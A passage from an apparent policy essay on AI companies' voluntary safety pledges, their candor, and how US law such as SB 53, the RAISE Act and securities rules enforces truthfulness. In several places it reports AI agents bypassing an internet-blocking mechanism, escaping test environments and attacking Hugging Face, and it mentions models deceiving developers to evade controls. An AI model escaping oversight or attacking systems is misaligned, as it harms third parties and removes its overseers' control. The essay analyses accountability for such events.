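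The next-lowest score was 34 per cent, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and half the companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poorer excuse here than for the lowest score, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides the exploitation of children. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, is high in large part because some companies make no such models and so had nothing to mark.

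We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business already fitted the commitments better. As with the Dutch banker's oath, there is no comparison group of similar companies that made no promises.

An earlier investigation found some of the same weaknesses using a different method. A year after the first announcement, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the original seven companies how they had kept their pledges, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on technical measures such as testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

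Companies tend to assess themselves generously. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues credited them only as public reporting, because they gave information-sharing points only for what companies shared beyond their public disclosures. They preferred a page on Anthropic's website that lists each of its commitments beside what the company has done to meet it. Such a page gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it doesn't prove that the company kept its promises.

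### Late reports and rewritten pledges

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google answered that it was keeping them. Google had called the March version "experimental", and much of the dispute was about whether a developer can let people use a model for weeks without counting it as released. A promise to publish within a fixed number of days of first public use would have settled the matter.

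Companies also change their pledges. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such change publicly. On Scanlon's account of promising, only the people who received a company's assurance can release the company from it. But a company that openly reserves the right to change its policy gives a weaker assurance, and readers have less reason to complain if it uses that right.

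Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Listing the changes is candid, but anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds first needs to check the current version.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

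The third set of pledges dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general, not for AI that outperforms all humans. The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

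The text fits on one page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
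2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers requires a company to tell the public, regulators or legislators what its auditor has found. The auditor's reports go only to the board. Investors can read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts, but the accord gives the people at risk from a catastrophe no right to read the opinion on its safety controls. The 2023 commitments required some publication but created no way to check whether companies had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments let the public verify them, but the accord keeps verification private.

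The accord included no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have since agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Have its own staff team watching over the safety of its models |
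| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce its roadmap for building technical controls, with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Set the minimum that those controls must achieve |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first check on compliance by independent board members, meeting as a committee |

Only the roadmap, which each company must "announce", is clearly meant for people outside the company. It should list the controls the company plans to build, but it doesn't have to include anything about what the company's models can do. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone had audited it. A company also only has to aim for its board committee to meet in January, so it could keep that pledge even if the committee didn't meet.

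Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, turning the measures into law may one day make sense. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start".

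The accord can reasonably be called "morally binding" because the signers made their commitment voluntarily and in public, to an audience that wanted it. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes them as writing that every company should develop its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", which makes the public a plausible promisee. But the signers promised the public controls and audits and did not promise to share the results, so anyone alleging a broken promise would first have to find out what was happening inside the company.

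Deutscher also points out that the companies had already adopted several of the measures, and that these measures don't always work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to block its internet access.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

On the day of the signing, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before that break-in to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Models later escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

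The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards after their warning, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. According to the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

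This is only a partial answer, because the two employees had managed to reach the executives and were complaining about what the executives did next. Still, the claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous sources, and companies receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong. The published accounts don't show whether better monitoring would have stopped the break-ins.

It is hard to identify a pledge that OpenAI broke. The company had promised in 2023 to test its models, and it was testing them. The closest match is its commitment to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues had already given OpenAI a zero on that commitment because they found no public evidence that such a team had the resources or authority to deal with risks. But they gave 13 other companies the same score, so it was not much of a warning about OpenAI in particular.

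No pledge required OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company that its staff had objected. The employees had no duty like that of licensed engineers, who must report being overruled, and they talked to reporters without permission.

The accord might help in a case like this, because someone who raised an alarm could take it to the internal team, which reports to a committee of the board as well as to the executives who want to launch on time. Brockman signed for OpenAI. Employees had told the Times that he and the company's security chief made many of its day-to-day security decisions, so he was promising a check on his own decisions.

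Whether employees will use the new channels depends partly on what happens to those who speak up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. They say the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and they fear it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies abandoning any commitment. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing that information, but even an unfounded suspicion of retaliation could discourage other employees from raising concerns.

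### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its 186-page August risk report that help from AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure was a test of the company's candor because such acceleration could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has prepared for, and Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for it.

Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report and showed it to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one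 of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

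A surgeon tells a patient that the risk of death is "not yet 2 per cent", having written in the file that it is just under 2 per cent and could plausibly be more. The statement is true, but it leaves out what the patient would most want to hear. By that standard, Anthropic's phrase was a half-truth, which even the weakest duty of candor rules out. It was a mild half-truth, since the company believed that the true figure was probably lower and had told readers that the acceleration was significant. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised by the news than by other people's surprise at it. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim.

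METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on the same day and covers the months after the August report. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They also thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this because, the study states, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

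Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that it had removed information that was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (White, 2026). She declined to give the committee the full report, and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

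White's reply is a good example of how to refuse a legislator honestly. Byrne learned that the evidence exists, who has it and why he can't have it, so he can now decide whether to press for it. But she doesn't discuss the wording of the August report. Her reason for secrecy is also hard to assess from outside, because a company would give the same reason whether it sincerely feared a faster race or merely wanted to protect its lead. A confidential briefing for the committee might have dealt with either concern. The Seoul commitments point towards something similar, although Anthropic's home government is in Washington, not London.

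### Did the pledges make failures easier to find?

Anthropic had published a specific claim and a threshold, so METR could compare the private evidence with both. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did so publicly and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports had also exposed a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. Sometimes writing a report exposed a problem without outside review. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in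 August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that it hadn't noticed before.

However, publication would not have exposed the half-truth without an outsider who had read the private version, and Anthropic set the terms of outside access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The METR team that studied the pace of research saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence, though METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of the risk reports,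 but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August one.

The pledges did much less to expose the ignored warnings at OpenAI. The public learned of them because two employees kept talking about them after executives stopped listening, and because reporters saw the emails. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports from their scoring, so a new round under the same rules would not lower OpenAI's score for what the Times found. Their method is good at showing where companies have published nothing, but it can't detect when a company publishes a great deal and ignores its own staff.

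Companies that publish more give their critics more errors to find. Anthropic issued a long report and let METR read the private one, which is how outsiders know that it described the acceleration of its research too favourably. A company that had never given a figure for the speed of its research could not have understated it. If journalists and legislators criticise only the misstatements they can document, cautious company lawyers will recommend shorter and vaguer reports. Critics could reduce the incentive to publish less by asking every company for the same figures and treating a refusal as seriously as an error.

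From 2027, all six signers of the accord should have auditors' reports, but as things stand, only their boards will be able to compare those reports with what the companies tell the public.

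## When the law turns a voluntary commitment into a duty to tell the truth

A court can order a company to hand over its private reports and then compare them with its public statements. But someone has to sue first, and breaking a public promise is not illegal on its own in the United States. The person suing must show that the promise, or a statement that turned out to be false, falls under a particular legal rule. The following rules are the most likely to apply to an AI company or researcher.

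| Legal rule | How much candor it can require | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whatever the contract says | Whoever made the promise |
| Negligent undertaking | Warning people who rely on a safety task when it fails | Whoever took on the task |
| Consumer protection law | Not misleading customers | Companies, and executives who take part |
| Securities fraud | Not misleading investors | Companies, and the people who make the statements |
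| Rules on selling shares to the public | Volunteering serious risks to investors | The company, its directors and the executives who sign |
| California's SB 53 | Not misleading anyone, and volunteering some risks to the public and the state | Companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Companies |
| Testimony under oath | Answering questions truthfully | The witness |

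### Contract

To enforce a contract, a person generally has to show that one side accepted the other's offer, that the terms are definite enough for a court to apply, and that each side gave something in return (consideration). A researcher's oath to humanity meets none of these conditions, because the public never accepted it and gave nothing for it, and no judge could work out what "benefit humanity" required before a particular launch. A signed warning about extinction isn't a contract either, since it contains no promise.

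Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise even though the promiser received nothing in return. The promiser must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on the promise, someone must have done so, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid an injustice. This is close to Scanlon's Principle F, except that the person suing has to point to something they did because of the promise. A hospital that bought an AI model after the developer promised to disclose dangerous test results might be able to do this, but someone who had never heard of the promise could not.

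A pledge on a company's website may not be enforceable as a contract. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, passengers sued the airline for breaking the privacy policy on its site. In Dyer v. Northwest Airlines (2004), a federal judge dismissed the contract claim because broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and because the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

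The contract a court is most likely to enforce against a researcher is a confidentiality agreement, which requires silence. It has definite terms, a named promisee and consideration in the form of a salary, so it is legally much stronger than an oath to humanity. An oath doesn't help a researcher escape such an agreement, but judges can refuse to enforce one that violates public policy, and a federal rule forbids companies from using one to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

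### Taking on a task that others rely on

American law does not usually require people to warn strangers about a danger that someone else poses. California's Supreme Court made an exception in Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), after a patient told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman and then killed her without anyone having warned her. The court based the therapist's duty on the special relationship with the patient. Later decisions and laws have mostly limited the duty to victims the therapist can identify. A researcher who sees an alarming test result can't identify the victims.

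A person can acquire a duty by taking on a task that protects others. The US Coast Guard chose to run a lighthouse on Chandeleur Island in the Gulf of Mexico, though it did not have to. The light went out, and a barge ran aground. In Indian Towing v. United States (1955), the Supreme Court held that because the government had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

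Lawyers call this negligent undertaking. Under the usual test, the defendant must have taken on a service that they should have recognised as necessary for other people's safety, and performed it so carelessly that someone suffered physical harm. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that somebody relied on the defendant to do the job.

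A signature on the 22-word extinction statement is not a service to anyone. A company's pledge to have outsiders test every model comes closer to being one, at least once the testing has begun. The lighthouse case suggests that if the company stopped the tests, it might have to tell the people relying on them. But few members of the public could prove they had relied on such a pledge, and they could not sue until someone had been hurt.

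In a pending case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) applies the theory to a chief executive, with a claim of negligent undertaking against Sam Altman alone. Lines is a Californian who survived a suicide attempt after weeks of increasingly delusional conversations with ChatGPT. He alleges that OpenAI had made internal teams responsible for safety testing, but that Altman took over and cut months of work to days so that OpenAI could release GPT-4o a day before a rival's model.

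The claim rests on what Altman allegedly did, not on anything he signed. If he had signed the extinction statement but taken no part in the testing, Lines would have no undertaking to sue him over. Unfortunately, this gives executives who are worried about being sued a reason to leave safety work to others.

### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The video-call company Zoom, for example, settled after the FTC accused it in 2020 of advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from reading customers' calls, while providing weaker security.

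An AI company that falsely advertised its models as having passed outside safety tests would run the same risk. A student who takes an oath at graduation would not, because the student isn't selling anything. Nor would someone who warns about extinction, because the warning is unlikely to mislead anyone into buying a subscription. The law also protects people as customers, but most of the people who would die in a catastrophe might never have used the product. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

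States have their own versions, and two attorneys general have used them against OpenAI this year. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it knew of the dangers, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Much of it concerns harm to individual users. It quotes OpenAI's line that safety is "core to our mission". The company's lawyers could argue that this is too vague to deceive anyone, but the claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is easier to test.

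California's case is closer to catastrophic risk. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But he says it missed or ignored signs that hundreds of AI agents had escaped, and learned of their attack on Hugging Face only when the victim told it. The attack had lasted about two and a half days. If Bonta proves this, OpenAI will struggle to dismiss "constant oversight" as a mere aspiration.

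Bonta also uses warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable. He points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he quotes current and former employees on the "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI. Signing a warning may not create a legal duty, but it can make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

### Misleading investors

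An investor who sues for securities fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 has more to prove. The investor must show that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and either intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless. The investor must also show that they relied on the statement when buying or selling, and lost money because of the deception.

Many suits fail at the start because courts treat the statement as puffery, too vague or aspirational for anyone to be entitled to rely on it. Codes of ethics are a common example. Hewlett-Packard had published standards of business conduct, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly endorsed them. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken them, partly by filing false expense reports, and the share price fell. In Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), a federal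 appeals court rejected the investors' claim. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it describes how people ought to behave and doesn't guarantee that they do. The court feared that treating a code as a guarantee could turn almost any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

The health insurer Cigna told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. Federal regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare plans and stopped it from enrolling new customers. In Singh v. Cigna (2019), another appeals court called the statements in the code "a textbook example of puffery" and ruled for the company.

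By this standard, most of the AI oaths and declarations are puffery too. A chief executive who endorsed the Asilomar Principles and then cut corners on safety would be in much the same position as Hurd.

Courts can rule differently when a company states facts. JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, told investors in its 2010 share offering that it had pollution-control equipment and monitoring teams on duty 24 hours a day. It didn't mention that the equipment was failing to stop serious pollution. In Meyer v. JinkoSolar (2014), an appeals court allowed the investors' suit to proceed because a reader could conclude from those details that the system basically worked.

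A signed statement that reducing extinction risk should be a priority is an opinion, and courts treat opinions more leniently than statements of fact. But the Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or omits facts that undercut the basis a reasonable investor would expect it to have. An executive who told investors "we believe our new model is safe" while withholding alarming test results would risk liability under this rule.

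If the executive said nothing at all, Rule 10b-5 would probably not apply. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

### Why lawyers prefer lofty promises

These cases give companies a reason to write vaguely. A plaintiff could not prove "We are committed to transparency" false, but could disprove "Outside experts test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons" by showing that the company skipped one test. In the tax experiment with honesty oaths, the most specific wordings increased honesty the most, but a lawyer who wanted to protect the company would delete such wording first.

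AI companies are more legally exposed by their descriptions of what they already do than by their pledges. "We test every model" is false if the company doesn't, whereas "We will test every model" states an intention, and failing to follow through does not show that the statement was a lie. A plaintiff usually has to prove that the company never meant to do the testing.

Companies can also respond to legal liability for their statements by saying less. In the 1990s Nike denied, in press releases and letters to universities and newspapers, that its Asian suppliers mistreated workers. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued over these denials. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that they were commercial speech, so the consumer laws applied even though Nike was taking part in a public debate. Nike then decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report.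 It later settled for $1.5 million, before any trial had established whether its statements were true.

Still, the law punishes companies for false specific statements, so a company that publishes an exact promise and keeps it faces little legal risk under these doctrines. Legislators can also decide what companies must disclose instead of leaving the choice to them.

### What SB 53 forbids

California turned voluntary commitments into a legal duty to tell the truth with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) forbids a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. The state does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement, bought anything or suffered harm, and the ban applies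 whether or not the company ever signed a pledge.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

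- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A disaster far smaller than human extinction can meet this definition. But if people lost control of AI gradually, through thousands of small decisions to hand over power, there might be no single incident that qualifies. The law also excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

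The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive's sincere but baseless optimism is no defence. According to the California State Assembly, the legislature added this exception late in the bill's passage and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

Anthropic's claim in August that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how hard a violation would be to prove. Anthropic had written privately that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that figure. But the public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate and was more directly about research speed than about any catastrophe, and the company could argue that it chose its words in good faith. A prosecutor with limited staff would probably look for a clearer case.

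One critic of the law, in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, thinks the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially if their views differ from the prevailing ones. The good-faith exception partly answers this worry, since an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not illegal, but a cautious lawyer will still consider an interview riskier than silence. Large developers are less free to stay silent, though, because SB 53 also requires them to publish information about these risks.

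### What SB 53 makes companies volunteer

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement comes closest to turning a voluntary pledge into law, since the companies had already promised such frameworks in Seoul. But each company still writes its own rules and can loosen them if it explains why.

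A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

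Under SB 53, the manager who wants the researcher to stay silent until the launch can lawfully wait. Nobody has died, so there is no critical safety incident to report, and the regular summaries need not cover the danger because it comes from outsiders' use of the model, not the company's internal use. On launch day, the company must publish at least a summary of the test results. It can remove dangerous details, but it can't pretend that the tests found nothing. Under the 2023 White House commitments, it could have withheld the results as too dangerous to publish.

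If the legislator asked in the meantime, a spokesperson who denied that such results existed could put the company in breach of the law. SB 53 does not require the company to answer the legislator, and it does not penalise individual employees for what they say.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

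### Has California enforced it?

In February, Fortune (2026) reported the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can.

The break-in at Hugging Face then exposed a gap in SB 53. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack did neither. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which companies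 can dispute. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law is broader in some respects, because it covers misleading statements about ordinary risks as well as catastrophic ones, and a company can violate it without meaning to deceive anyone.

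*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of California's SB 53 as producing evidence for later policies, by trusting companies to manage their risks while giving public bodies ways to check. That checking is still at an early stage. The state's first annual reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers are due from 1 January 2027, and they will contain only anonymized, aggregated information.

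### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 gives some employees a right to speak, but not a duty. A frontier developer may not punish "covered" employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

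The whistleblower protections cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but an engineer who sees the results by chance probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, mostly when they report that someone has broken the law.

The permitted recipients are the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate. Journalists, the public and state legislators are not on the list, although the general law protects testimony about illegal conduct to any public body holding an inquiry. If a legislator merely telephones outside such an inquiry, the researcher would be safer taking the results to the attorney general, who may pass the report to the legislature.

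SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform directors and officers at least every quarter. This is part of what the 2024 right-to-warn letter requested. The letter also asked for a right to go to the public, which SB 53 does not give.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an extensive amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

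New York's RAISE Act will cover models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same words. Developers must also publish a report before or when they release a model. So the RAISE Act, like SB 53, gives companies a duty not to mislead and a duty to volunteer some information.

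Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. Ziosi notes that Illinois has a similar framework. If several states punish the same false statement, a company could face several penalties, but even their total would be small for a company of this size.

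### Telling investors about the end of the world

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC and describe the main risks of the investment. Before the AI companies filed theirs, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how lawyers would word it.

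Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026. It warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share offering (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

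This duty requires companies to volunteer information, and anyone can read what they disclose. But they have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor, which may leave out what people need to know to stay alive. Anthropic tells investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". The filing doesn't have to include what a health department would need to prepare for a pandemic, even though a pandemic would also hurt the share price.

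The length also serves the company's own interests, because investors who lose money have a weaker claim if it warned them about what went wrong. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of, and readers may be unable to tell how seriously the company takes any one warning among 93 pages of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

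Facebook told investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, because describing something as only a possibility can mislead people if it has already happened. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that warns that its models "could" escape its controls when it knows that one already has.

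A signature on a registration statement also has legal consequences that a signature on an open letter lacks. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors must sign. Once the registration takes effect, investors can sue every signer if the statement contains a serious falsehood or omits something important that it had to include. Individual signers have a defense if they can prove that they investigated properly and reasonably believed what they signed. Schneier signed the extinction statement without paying enough attention to the word "extinction", and someone who signed a registration statement that carelessly would struggle to use this defense.

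### Answering under oath

The oath with the most legal force is the one that witnesses swear. A researcher who knowingly lies under oath about something important at a congressional hearing commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. Lying to a committee's investigators is a crime even without an oath. These laws generally don't cover an informal phone call with one member of Congress, which gives the member a good reason to arrange a hearing.

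A committee can also compel answers with a subpoena, and a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from obeying it. The researcher is personally bound to answer when asked.

Her questions would need to be precise. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, which was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in Bronston v. United States (1973) because a misleading answer that is literally true is not perjury, and it was the lawyer's job to notice and ask again. A researcher asked about biological weapons could likewise avoid perjury by talking truthfully about only the tests that went well.

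Companies have more ways to resist. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI in September. In the complaint that followed, Bonta says the company sent little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the public might otherwise never have learned.

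### When speaking leads to a lawsuit

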